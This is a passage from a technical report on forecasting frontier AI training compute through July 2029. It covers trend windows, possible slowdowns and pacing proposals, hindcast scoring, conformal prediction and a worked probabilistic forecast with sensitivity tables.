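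A forecaster can also average the growth rates from several windows instead of choosing one. The top-10 growth rate is 5.3x a year since 2010 and 4.2x since 2018, and leading language models have grown 5x a year since 2020. If GPT-6 Astra at 10^27 FLOP is the record in December 2026, the largest run has grown 1.6x a year since Grok 4. Averaging the logarithms of these four rates gives 3.7x a year, or about 9×10^28 FLOP in July 2029. The 1.6x rate depends on two rough estimates, yet it gets a quarter of the weight. Since each rate may correspond to a different future, we would pool the forecasts from the different windows rather than average the rates.

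Compute forecasters lack the data for most of the more refined methods. Estimating the best window requires the size and date of the break, and testing windows against past outcomes requires many outcomes. Forecasters can still start from the latest value and combine several windows with equal weights, because neither method requires estimating anything about the break.

### Has growth already slowed?

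We can combine the formula with the record since Grok 4. With two past breaks, the formula gives a 19% chance of a new one within 17 months. If about three-quarters of breaks are slowdowns, the chance of a slowdown is 15% before looking at the evidence.

The record would have reached 10^27.69 FLOP by December 2026 if growth had continued at 5x a year, and 10^27.26 if it had slowed to 2.5x a year. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 10^27.0. Combining 17 months of random-walk error with an error of 0.29 orders of magnitude in the estimate gives a standard deviation of 0.37. The estimate is 4.6 times as likely under the slower rate, which raises the chance of a slowdown from 15% to 45%.

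That is too high, because the record moves in jumps. Adding 0.30 for the timing of new records lowers the likelihood ratio to 2.5 and the chance of a slowdown to 30%. Undisclosed runs would lower it further. The comparison also assumes that any slowdown began right after Grok 4 and that growth dropped immediately to 2.5x. We think a slowdown is about twice as likely as it was, but continued fast growth is still more likely than not.

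Slower chip sales, the move to reinforcement learning and better training methods could each explain a slowdown. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need a lot of it. If he is right, companies could keep buying chips at the old rate while their largest training runs stopped growing.

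OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen faster, but this should not by itself raise a forecast of training compute, because better methods can lower loss without larger runs. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a kinked line to OpenAI's published data and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss also fell steeply in 2026, though most of its models that year used less than 10^26 FLOP.

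### Pacing proposals as a possible break

A slowdown could also be deliberate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for companies to improve AI models more slowly. He proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then agreements with other governments. He adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

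The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared in November. It outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint, and it calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the sequel in which Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects.

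A single delay of six weeks is too short to count as a change in the growth rate. If record training compute grows 5x a year, the delay lowers it by 0.08 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.2, and only if Anthropic would otherwise have held the record. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to post-training anyway. Repeated delays would matter more. If every developer added six weeks to a yearly cycle, growth would drop from 5x to 4.2x a year and the July 2029 record would be about half as large.

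The delayed run may also be smaller than the trend requires. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that it will use about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. He had expected 6×10^27 before Anthropic's disclosure about its earlier models. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would reach 1.25×10^28 by July 2027, about eight times his new guess. Given his earlier misses, this guess deserves little weight.

Anthropic's other commitment is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. This does not limit the size of training runs. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that the commitment would hardly slow anything down, and that seems right for training compute.

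OpenAI's proposal could have a larger effect. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and wait at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. He expects new transformative capabilities when OpenAI's measure falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. The company's unreleased November model is already at 0.732, according to 机器之心. At the pace since February 2026, the next models would reach 0.70 within about three months. Even at the slower pace of 2022 to 2025, they would reach it in a year and a half, well before July 2029.

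A binding limit on loss, however, could shrink pretraining runs year by year, because better methods reach the same loss with less computation. But Kaplan warns that such a limit would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, so the record for training compute might keep growing through post-training.

Agreeing on a number would also be difficult. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes Anthropic's loss per token look lower.

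Some people want much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. If governments did this, the largest training run could stay near its current size.

A forecaster can turn these proposals into a probability by splitting the question in two. If there is a 20% chance that leading developers accept binding limits before mid-2029, and a 25% chance that such limits would cap the compute of the largest training run rather than pretraining loss or how companies use their models, then the chance of a policy that freezes the record is 5%. Both inputs are guesses, but a forecaster can debate each separately and revise one when a bill passes or a negotiation fails.

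### A break with its own distribution

Many forecasters account for a possible slowdown by lowering the growth rate a little, say from 5x to 4x a year. This moves the entire band down without widening it, and makes continued growth at 5x look unlikely although nothing has ruled it out.

A better way is to simulate the break. Each round of the simulation first randomly determines whether a break occurs. If one does, it draws a date and a new growth rate, which applies from that date on. In this example, the chance of a break is 43%, made up of 33% for a slowdown to 2.5x a year and 10% for a speed-up to 10x. Training compute for language models grew at about the higher rate before they caught up with the frontier. A break is equally likely on any date in the four years after Grok 4, and the random walk's standard deviation stays at 0.41 throughout.

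| Forecast for July 2029 (log10 FLOP) | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding 10^29.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year, no break | 28.83 | 29.50 | 30.17 | 50% |
| Growth lowered to 4x by feel | 28.43 | 29.11 | 29.78 | 17% |
| 43% chance of a break | 28.33 | 29.39 | 30.31 | 42% |

Simulating the break lowers the bottom of the band by half an order of magnitude and barely changes the median. The top rises slightly, to about 2×10^30 FLOP. Chip supply probably wouldn't allow that much, so a full forecast should also apply the supply limit. The probability of a record below 2×10^28 FLOP rises from well under 1% to about 5%.

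The 5th percentile depends much more on the size of the slowdown than on the number of past breaks. Counting one break instead of two raises it to 28.46, and counting three lowers it to 28.26. If growth fell to 1.5x a year, as in the 2022 projection, it would be 27.67. Forecasters' effort is therefore better spent on estimating how slow growth could become than on dating old breaks.

The simulation can include a freeze as another branch. If the freeze has the 5% chance estimated above, taken from the probability of no break, and starts at a random date, the 5th percentile falls from 28.33 to 28.12 and the median by only 0.04. The simulation should also reflect the evidence from 2026. If there is a 30% chance that growth slowed soon after Grok 4, more of the breaks should come early, when they have the most time to lower the record.

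The break should be added only to forecasts that assume unchanged growth. The 3.2x and 2.5x members of the pool already assume a slowdown that began in July 2025, so adding another would count the same possibility twice. Equal weights give those two members a combined probability of two-thirds, well above the one-in-three chance of a slowdown used here, and both members start the slowdown four years before the target date. That is a stronger claim than the history of breaks supports, so a forecaster who keeps equal weights needs the evidence on chips, run length and the recent record to justify it.

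## Testing the bands against past outcomes

The width of every band so far depends on assumed numbers, such as the size of yearly shocks and the chance of a break. A forecaster can check these assumptions with a hindcast, a forecast made with only the data available at an earlier date and then compared with what happened. Hindcasts of training compute can expose a badly wrong method, but there are far too few independent outcomes to show that a band is calibrated.

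### Running a hindcast without later data

To hindcast from June 2020, a forecaster fits the trend to the data as they stood that month, issues a full distribution for July 2025, and only then looks up the outcome. Deleting every model released after June 2020 from today's database does not recreate the original data, because analysts have since changed the records of older models.

Some models enter Epoch AI's database long after their release because a paper can take years to reach 1,000 citations, one of the ways a model qualifies as notable. When Epoch AI looked at a year-old copy of the database, the number of notable models started to fall in an earlier year than in the current version. The most recent years are therefore probably always incomplete, and a hindcast from today's database includes models that few people considered important at the time.

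Analysts also revise their compute estimates. In 2018, OpenAI's estimate for a machine-translation system included a guessed factor of about 32 for the production version's extra data. Better information could change such an estimate by more than a factor of 10. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* lists a "last modified" date for each record, but not the earlier value. Epoch AI's *Changelog* covers documentation and presentation, not revisions to individual estimates. A forecaster therefore needs an archived copy of the database or figures published at the time. The 98 estimates in the 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues would work for a hindcast from early 2022.

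Later knowledge can also enter a test through the choice of method. Epoch AI adopted its top-10 definition of the frontier in 2024, after seeing that its earlier definition was more sensitive to outliers, so a test that applies the new definition to 2020 benefits from hindsight. The safest procedure is to write down the definition, data window, combination rule and band width before looking at any outcome, and to use the same choices for every starting date.

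Hindcasts also need a rule for which compute estimate counts as the outcome. The running example asks for the largest run known by the target date, so its hindcasts should use the record as estimated on that date. A forecaster who wants the true record should use the latest estimate instead. The RAND Forecasting Initiative question about a 10^27 FLOP run before June 2027 defines its target clearly, but GPT-6 Astra is estimated at nearly 10^27 FLOP, so a small revision to that estimate could still change the answer.

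Errors in estimates of past training compute can make a well-calibrated band seem too narrow. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sorts its estimates by confidence, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Suppose a forecaster's 80% bands for the true record are perfectly calibrated, and the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.41 orders of magnitude. The bands would contain about 70% of outcomes measured by "confident" estimates, but only 53% of those measured by "likely" ones. A band for the estimated record should therefore include estimation error.

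### Scoring a whole distribution

Counting hits and misses ignores how wide a band is and how far away the outcome landed. The pinball loss measures the error of a single quantile. If q is the forecast quantile at level p and y is the outcome, then:

loss = p × (y − q) if y is at or above q

loss = (1 − p) × (q − y) if y is below q

For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. For a forecast q of the p quantile, raising q slightly reduces the penalty by p per unit if the outcome is above q and increases it by 1 − p per unit if the outcome is below. The expected reduction and increase are equal when the probability of an outcome below q is p, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the quantile they believe.

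The weighted interval score combines several quantiles:

weighted interval score = 2 × average pinball loss

The quantiles are usually the median and the two ends of one or more intervals. Lower scores are better. On the logarithmic scale, the score is in orders of magnitude. For a forecast with no band, it equals the distance between forecast and outcome.

The table scores the July 2029 forecast that served earlier to explain quantiles against two possible records.

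| Quantile | Forecast | Loss if the record is 28.8 | Loss if the record is 27.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.0 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 50% | 29.0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60 |
| 90% | 29.8 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.20 |
| Weighted interval score | | 0.19 | 0.65 |

A related measure, the interval score, judges one interval at a time. For an interval with stated probability 1 − α, it is

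interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome lies outside

A 90% interval therefore pays 20 points for every unit of a miss, and an 80% interval pays 10.

The standard calibration check computes the probability integral transform F(y), the quantile level at which each outcome landed in its forecast distribution, and looks for an even spread of these values. Values bunched near 0 and 1 mean that the bands are too narrow, and values bunched in the middle mean that they are too wide. With only four values, the check has little power. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level would reject calibration if all four outcomes landed above the 62nd percentile, but not if they all landed between the 40th and 60th.

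The next table compares four past extrapolations with Grok 4, the record in July 2025.

| Extrapolation | Forecast for July 2025 (log10 FLOP) | Error against Grok 4 (26.7) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend from AlphaGo Zero | 31.4 | 4.7 too high |
| Epoch AI's 2022 projection for 2025 | 25.9 | 0.8 too low |
| 3.2x a year from GPT-3 | 26.1 | 0.6 too low |
| 6.9x a year from GPT-3 | 27.8 | 1.1 too high |

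All four errors depend on the same rough estimate for Grok 4, so they are not four separate tests.

### OpenAI's 2018 trend

The 3.4-month doubling time comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.6×10^19 FLOP). AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much, or roughly 1.5×10^23 FLOP. Compute would have doubled about 27 more times by July 2025, 93 months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, if the trend had continued. That would put it at 10^31.4 FLOP, about 50,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

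OpenAI aimed for estimates correct to within a factor of two or three, so errors in the data explain almost none of this miss. The extrapolated growth rate was too fast almost from the start, and by the release of GPT-3 in May 2020 the extended trend was about 300 times too high.

A random-walk model would still have missed the outcome. With yearly shocks of 0.18 orders of magnitude and five past changes, its 90% band for July 2025 would have been ±1.7 orders of magnitude, but the outcome was 4.7 below the median. The band would have reached the outcome only with yearly shocks of about 0.5. Shocks of that size are within the range that Farmer and Lafond's data suggest for very fast-growing technologies, but few forecasters would have chosen them after five years of steady growth.

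A simple cost check, which a forecaster could have done in 2018, would have helped more. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and that the world's total hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. A run of 10^31.4 FLOP would use about 170 million times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If AlphaGo Zero's hardware cost $5 million, the cost of computing fell tenfold every four years, and runs stayed the same length, the 2025 cluster would have cost about $10 trillion, ten times the world's yearly hardware budget.

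OpenAI did not forecast a number for 2025. It said that cost would eventually limit the trend and that past trends could not show how long this one would last. It argued only that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon. The failure is therefore evidence against extending a short trend for almost eight years, not against OpenAI's judgement. Rounding the doubling time to 3.5 months, as *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) does, also lowers the 2025 figure by 0.2 orders of magnitude.

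### The 2022 projection

Epoch AI's 2022 projection, which assumed a slowdown, put the largest training run in 2025 at 10^25.90 FLOP, with a range from 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. At the start of the year, the largest run in Epoch AI's list of large models was within that range: Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5.0×10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.70. In February, xAI released Grok-3, which was well above the range at 10^26.66. Grok 4, released in July, was slightly higher.

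The projection's formula counts years from 2022, which suggests that "2025" means the start of the year. On that reading the projection was a hit, but it would have become a miss within two months. If the target was instead July, half a year of projected growth moves the top of the range up to only about 10^26.4, still below Grok 4's estimated compute. Even if Grok 4 used only a third of that estimate, it would be just above the original range.

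The hit on 1 January is less certain, because Gemini Ultra would be above the range if it used 2.8 times the estimated compute, and Epoch AI marks the estimate as low-precision.

The table of projections doesn't state a probability for the range, but the chart shades two standard deviations around the median, which would normally mean about 95%. Treated as a 95% interval, the forecast has a weighted interval score of 0.08 on 1 January and 0.65 in July. A single jump in the record made the score eight times worse, with no change in the method. A fair test would set the scoring date in advance or average the score over the whole year.

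The forecast was presented as a projection, not a prediction, so the miss mainly shows what happens if a reader uses its range as a prediction interval.

### Two growth rates from before GPT-3

Epoch AI fitted growth rates of 3.2x a year to all notable models from before GPT-3 and 6.9x a year to frontier models from the same period. Extrapolating from GPT-3's 3×10^23 FLOP at these rates gives 10^26.1 and 10^27.8 FLOP in July 2025. Grok 4, at 10^26.7 FLOP, falls between the two.

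This is weaker support than it appears. The two projections differ by a factor of about 50, and nobody had attached a probability to the range between them. A forecaster interested in the largest run would probably have chosen the frontier rate and overestimated compute by a factor of 12. Including the slower rate looks wise partly because we know the outcome.

The rates are also partly based on information that wasn't available in 2020. Epoch AI calculated them in 2024 by selecting early models from a database of 333 compute estimates, and some of the database's estimates for older models were made after 2020.

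Despite those reservations, the case can illustrate how combination rules work in a hindcast. With yearly shocks of 0.18 and ten past changes, each forecast has a standard deviation of 0.50 after five years. The next table shows how the two forecasts and two equally weighted combinations score against Grok 4.

| Forecast | 80% band (log10 FLOP) | Level at which Grok 4 landed | Weighted interval score |
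|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x a year | 25.4 to 26.8 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 6.9x a year | 27.1 to 28.5 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Quantile averaging | 26.2 to 27.6 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Linear pool | 25.6 to 28.2 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Both combinations scored better than either forecast alone. Quantile averaging scored best because Grok 4 landed near the middle of the two forecasts. If the record had matched either forecast's median, the pool would have scored slightly better, 0.46 against 0.48, so this one outcome is no reason to prefer either rule.

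GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra also fell between the two projections for their release dates. All three models tested therefore fell within the range, but all three tests use the same starting point and the same pair of growth rates. Given that GPT-4 was within the range, Gemini Ultra was likely to be as well, since it was released only nine months later.

### Epoch AI's test of its model counts

Epoch AI also tested its method for predicting how many models exceed a given amount of compute. It fitted the trend to data up to 2022 and predicted the number of new models in 2024 above each of four thresholds. The predictions missed by five models on average. When it used data only up to 2019, its forecasts for 2024 missed by 8.5. Epoch AI takes this as some assurance that its projections to 2030 are "in the right ballpark".

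The test provides evidence against a gross failure, since large language models barely existed in 2019. But it doesn't measure coverage, because it scores the central prediction and not the band. An average miss of five models is also a larger relative error for a threshold that three models passed than for one that 40 passed.

The eight predictions are not independent, because they all concern 2024 and every model above the highest threshold is also above the other three. The test splits today's data by date, so the earlier data still includes later revisions. The count for 2024 may also rise as analysts add more models. The test leaves out the spending scenarios.

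A better test will soon be possible. In May 2025, Epoch AI published a projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a conservative scenario of about 10 and an aggressive one of 80. Later data could not have influenced these numbers, but scoring them will be hard because so few leading models now have compute estimates.

### How little a few hits prove

If a method's bands cover a share c of outcomes, the chance that five independent outcomes all fall inside them is c^5. That chance is 5% at 55% coverage and 17% at 70% coverage. So if all five outcomes fall inside the bands, that rules out only coverage below about 55% at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level.

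Reliably distinguishing 80% coverage from 70% takes many more outcomes. A test needs about 110 independent outcomes to have a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a method with 80% coverage and an 80% chance of catching one with 70% coverage. Collecting that many from non-overlapping four-year forecasts would take about 440 years.

Overlapping hindcasts add little independent evidence. The 16 years from 2010 to 2026 allow 13 four-year hindcasts starting a year apart, but neighbouring ones share three of their four yearly shocks, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.75. For judging the average error, the 13 hindcasts are equivalent to only about 3.6 independent ones. Starting a new hindcast every month would produce 145 hindcasts but no more information than the 13.

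Hindcasts are a weaker test if they all fall within a period of steady growth. Suppose a band contains 95% of outcomes when growth stays the same but only 30% when it changes. With a 43% chance of a change in any four-year period, overall coverage is 67%. Yet the outcomes of five independent hindcasts from steady periods would all fall within the band 77% of the time. These hindcasts would test whether the band allows for ordinary scatter, but not whether it allows for a change in growth, which is the larger risk.

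Failures can be more informative. The 2018 trend missed by so much that one case is enough to reject a narrow band around a short, fast trend, but we can't tell from it how wide the band for 2029 should be.

### Setting the width from past errors

Conformal prediction avoids assuming a normal distribution or a particular size of yearly shock. It takes the errors of past forecasts, ignores their signs and sorts them from smallest to largest. With n past errors and a desired coverage of 1 − α, the band extends on each side of the new forecast by the kth smallest error, where

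k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n past errors and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors. The chance that it is no larger than the kth smallest past error is therefore at least k/(n + 1), whatever distribution the errors follow.

An 80% band needs at least four past errors, a 90% band at least nine, and a 95% band at least 19. With exactly nine errors, the 90% band's half-width is the largest of them. The four non-overlapping four-year periods since 2010 could support at most an 80% band, and only if the forecaster had enough earlier data to make the first forecast.

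Even with nine exchangeable errors, the 90% coverage holds only on average over many possible sets of nine. A particular set may contain no large errors by luck, which would make the band too narrow. A 90% band from nine errors has a one-in-ten chance of covering less than 77% of future outcomes, and an 80% band from four errors has the same chance of covering less than 56%.

A forecaster could use one-year errors, since more of them exist, but those support a band for only one year ahead. Extending the band to four years requires a formula such as the random walk's, which brings back the assumptions that conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

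A regime change breaks exchangeability because the new error comes from different conditions than the old ones. Suppose nine past errors came from a period of steady growth, and such errors have a standard deviation of 0.41 orders of magnitude. The largest, which sets the half-width of the 90% band, would typically be about 0.73. If growth then fell from 5x to 2.5x a year at the start of the next four-year period, the forecast would be 1.2 orders of magnitude too high on average, and the band would contain the outcome only about one time in eight.

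Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version in 2021. After every outcome, it changes the miss rate used for the next band:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the band and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, one miss lowers the rate from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next band. Over a long enough run, the average miss rate approaches the target even if conditions keep changing.

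That guarantee is useful for daily or weekly forecasts, but with γ = 0.05 it takes 380 outcomes to ensure that average coverage is within five percentage points of the target. The method also widens the band only after a miss, and forecasters learn of a miss in a four-year forecast only four years after issuing the band. A miss rate of 5.5% requires at least 18 past errors, so with nine the next band would be infinitely wide.

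Weighted versions count some past errors more heavily than others, usually the recent ones. This reduces the influence of an old regime, and Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues have shown that the loss of coverage is limited if the heavily weighted errors resemble the new one. But discounting also reduces the effective number of errors, which is a problem when the record is already short. If the latest error counts 10% less than the new one, and each earlier error counts 10% less than the one after it, nine errors can support a finite band of at most 85%. A longer record would raise that limit, but never to 90%.

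Other weighted versions give more weight to past cases that resemble present conditions, such as years with similar growth in chip sales. They can correct for changes in how often familiar conditions occur. But no weighting can account for conditions that have never occurred, such as a slowdown after several companies have built clusters worth tens of billions of dollars, because there are no past errors from those conditions to weight.

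### Widening the band and what it costs

Since compute's history is too short, a forecaster can use error sizes from other technologies. One option is to double the random walk's error variance, in line with Farmer and Lafond's test, which multiplies the standard deviation by √2, from 0.41 to 0.58. Another is to take one four-year error from each of their 53 technologies, divide each error by the standard deviation the formula gives for it, and use the 53 results for conformal prediction. A 90% band would then use the 49th smallest result.

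Borrowing forecast errors from other technologies gets around the shortage of compute data by assuming that compute behaves like a random draw from those technologies. The borrowed errors are probably a better guide to uncertainty than nine years of smooth growth, but they may be too small because compute grows faster than any of those technologies.

A forecaster can test how well the bands handle breaks in the trend by simulating thousands of series with changes in growth, applying the full method to each one and counting how often the band contains the outcome. A simpler calculation uses the earlier example of a 33% chance of a slowdown to 2.5x growth and a 10% chance of a speed-up to 10x. In that example, the ordinary 90% band for 5x growth, from 28.83 to 30.17, would contain the outcome only 75% of the time. It would have to be about 1.5 times as wide to reach 90%.

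The simulation can generate any number of outcomes, but its results depend on the trend breaks built into it. Lowering the chance of a break from 43% to 28% raises the ordinary band's coverage from 75% to 80%. The simulation can therefore show that a method fails under plausible conditions, but not how often those conditions will occur.

The simplest remedy is to multiply the band's width by a factor and state that factor. If the original band was right, widening it worsens the expected interval score. For normal errors, making a 90% band 1.5 times too wide raises the score by 22%, and making it twice too wide raises it by 60%. Making the band too narrow by the same factors raises the score by 20% and 52%, so the score gives no advantage to erring on the wide side.

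Uncertainty about the right width does favour some widening. Suppose the true standard deviation is equally likely to be as stated or twice as large. In units of the stated standard deviation, the expected score of the 90% band (lower is better) is 8.3 without widening, 7.1 with a factor of 1.5 and 7.4 with a factor of 2. The factor of 1.5 scores best because it reduces the heavy penalty for large misses without adding the full extra width to every band.

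We would use a factor of 1.5 for a forecast that assumes constant growth. This figure is a judgement based on the simulation and the borrowed errors, not an estimate from past outcomes. Because the remedies overlap, a forecast that already includes simulated breaks or uses Farmer and Lafond's larger errors should not get this factor as well.

### Can a deliberately wide band still be useful?

Bands can achieve good coverage by being too wide to be useful, which is why the scores penalize width. But bands widened by a factor of 1.5 are still informative. For the 5x forecast, which has a median of 10^29.5 FLOP, the widened distribution gives a 99% chance that the record will exceed 10^28 FLOP by July 2029. An EU regulator deciding whether a 10^25 FLOP threshold will still single out the very largest models does not need a narrower band.

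Widening the band raises the forecast chance of a record above 10^30 FLOP from 11% to 21%, and of one below 10^28.5 FLOP from under 1% to about 5%. An electricity planner or an investor might act differently on those numbers. If the narrow band is overconfident, it seems useful because it understates risks that these users would want to know about.

The objection is stronger when a forecaster can choose the width after seeing criticism, or when the forecast is never checked against an outcome. If the forecaster publishes the original band, the widening factor and the final band together, others can score both bands. One-year forecasts made with the same method also help, because their outcomes arrive sooner and their bands are narrower. With 15 past changes and a widening factor of 1.5, the 80% band one year ahead runs from the central forecast divided by 2.3 to the central forecast multiplied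 by 2.3. A few years of these forecasts would show whether the yearly shocks are much larger than 0.18, but would provide little evidence about the chance of a lasting change in growth.

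## A complete forecast for mid-2029, worked through

The forecast for July 2029 takes seven steps. Many of its inputs are judgements, and the word "stipulated" marks each of them.

1. Define the target. It is the training compute of the largest single run known on 1 July 2029, including post-training, according to estimates public on that day.
2. Fix the start. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 5×10^26 FLOP, or 10^26.7, in July 2025.
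3. List the member forecasts. Growth of 5x, 3.2x and 2.5x a year gives medians of 10^29.5, 10^28.7 and 10^28.3. The rates come from data or simple extensions of data. It is stipulated that each rate lasts four years and that each forecast has a standard deviation of 0.4.
4. Pool them. The three members go into a linear pool with equal weights (stipulated).
5. Add a regime change. The pool gets a weight of 0.57, and a separate distribution for a change in the growth rate gets 0.43. That weight comes from the break formula, but the count of two past breaks behind it is stipulated. The distribution is normal with centre 28.5 and standard deviation 0.9 (all stipulated).
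6. Check the result against the existing record, the supply of chips, the likely cost and outside forecasts.
7. Publish the band with everything a reader would need to reproduce and score it.

The centre of 28.5 corresponds to average growth of 2.8x a year. The middle 80% of the regime-change distribution runs from about 1.5x to 5.5x a year, which covers everything from near-stagnation to growth slightly faster than before.

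With Φ for the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the complete forecast is

P(record ≤ x) = 0.19 × [Φ((x − 29.5)/0.4) + Φ((x − 28.7)/0.4) + Φ((x − 28.3)/0.4)] + 0.43 × Φ((x − 28.5)/0.9)

Each member has a weight of 0.57/3, or 0.19. At x = 28, the three members together contribute 0.0507 and the regime change 0.1244. The chance of a record at or below 10^28 FLOP is therefore 0.1751, and the chance of a larger one is about 82%.

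The median forecast is about 5×10^28 FLOP (10^28.7), a hundred times Grok 4's training compute. The 80% band runs from 10^27.7 to 10^29.7 FLOP, and the chance of exceeding 10^29 FLOP is about 35%. We would not apply the widening factor of 1.5 here, because the forecast already includes a regime change.

About 2% of the distribution lies below 10^27 FLOP, but the record cannot fall, and GPT-6 Astra is already at about that level if the estimate of its training compute is right. Moving that 2% up to 10^27 FLOP corrects this without changing the band.

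### Chips and money

A training run could reach the bottom of the band, 10^27.7 operations, without any new construction. Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, it could perform about 5×10^27 operations in 100 days, which is almost exactly 10^27.7. A lower record in 2029 would mean that nobody had used today's largest site for a 100-day run, or that nobody outside the company could estimate the compute used in such a run.

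The median requires more than that. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took 2×10^25 FLOP, that is 4.5×10^27 FLOP a month, so a run at the median would occupy the site for about eleven months. A developer would probably use several sites or a newer one. At the top of the band, a nine-month run would need about 53 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the world total projected earlier for the end of 2028.

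A cost check gives a similar result. Grok 4's training run cost about $490 million, and Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023. If the cost per unit of training compute falls at the same rate, a run would cost about $1 billion at the bottom of the band, $10 billion at the median and $100 billion at the top. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) mentions a $750 billion compute bill in Anthropic's draft S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Spending $100 billion on one model is therefore no longer absurd, though it would still be an enormous commitment, since the $750 billion is for the whole company.

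### How much each choice matters

The table changes one choice at a time. The last row replaces both the pool and the stipulated regime-change distribution with the earlier simulation of breaks in 5x growth.

| Forecast | 80% band (log10 FLOP) | Median | Chance above 10^28 | Chance above 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built above | 27.73 to 29.70 | 28.68 | 82% | 35% |
| Members combined by quantile averaging | 27.82 to 29.44 | 28.75 | 87% | 32% |
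| Members combined by precision weighting | 27.84 to 29.27 | 28.78 | 88% | 26% |
| No regime change | 28.03 to 29.72 | 28.78 | 91% | 39% |
| Regime-change weight of 0.30 | 27.83 to 29.70 | 28.71 | 85% | 36% |
| Regime-change weight of 0.55 | 27.63 to 29.69 | 28.64 | 80% | 33% |
| True start a third of the estimate | 27.25 to 29.22 | 28.20 | 61% | 16% |
| True start three times the estimate | 28.21 to 30.17 | 29.15 | 94% | 58% |
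| 3.2x and 2.5x members at a quarter of the pool each | 27.75 to 29.79 | 28.81 | 84% | 42% |
| 3.2x and 2.5x members dropped | 27.84 to 29.94 | 29.26 | 88% | 63% |
| 5x growth with simulated breaks only | 28.58 to 30.08 | 29.39 | 98% | 75% |

The forecast depends most on whether the two slower extrapolations stay in the pool. Dropping them raises the median almost fourfold and the chance of exceeding 10^29 FLOP from 35% to 63%. A threefold error in the starting value has the second-largest effect. The combination rule mainly affects the top of the band, which precision weighting lowers by a factor of 2.7.

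The weight on a regime change took the most work to estimate but has little effect on the forecast. Raising it from 0.30 to 0.55 lowers the chance of exceeding 10^29 FLOP only from 36% to 33%, because the pool is already wide and leans towards slow growth. Without the slower members of the pool, the same change would lower that chance from 71% to 56%.

A forecaster who doesn't know the direction of an error in the starting value should widen the band instead of shifting it. Adding a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every member and to the regime change gives a band of 27.6 to 29.8, only slightly wider than before.

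### Counting the slowdown twice

The forecast has a serious flaw because it counts a possible slowdown twice. The 3.2x and 2.5x members, which together hold 38% of the total weight, already assume a slowdown. The regime change then adds more slow growth, since 87% of its distribution lies below the 5x projection. In all, about 75% of the weight is on growth slower than 5x, whereas the simulation of breaks put the chance of a slowdown at 33%.

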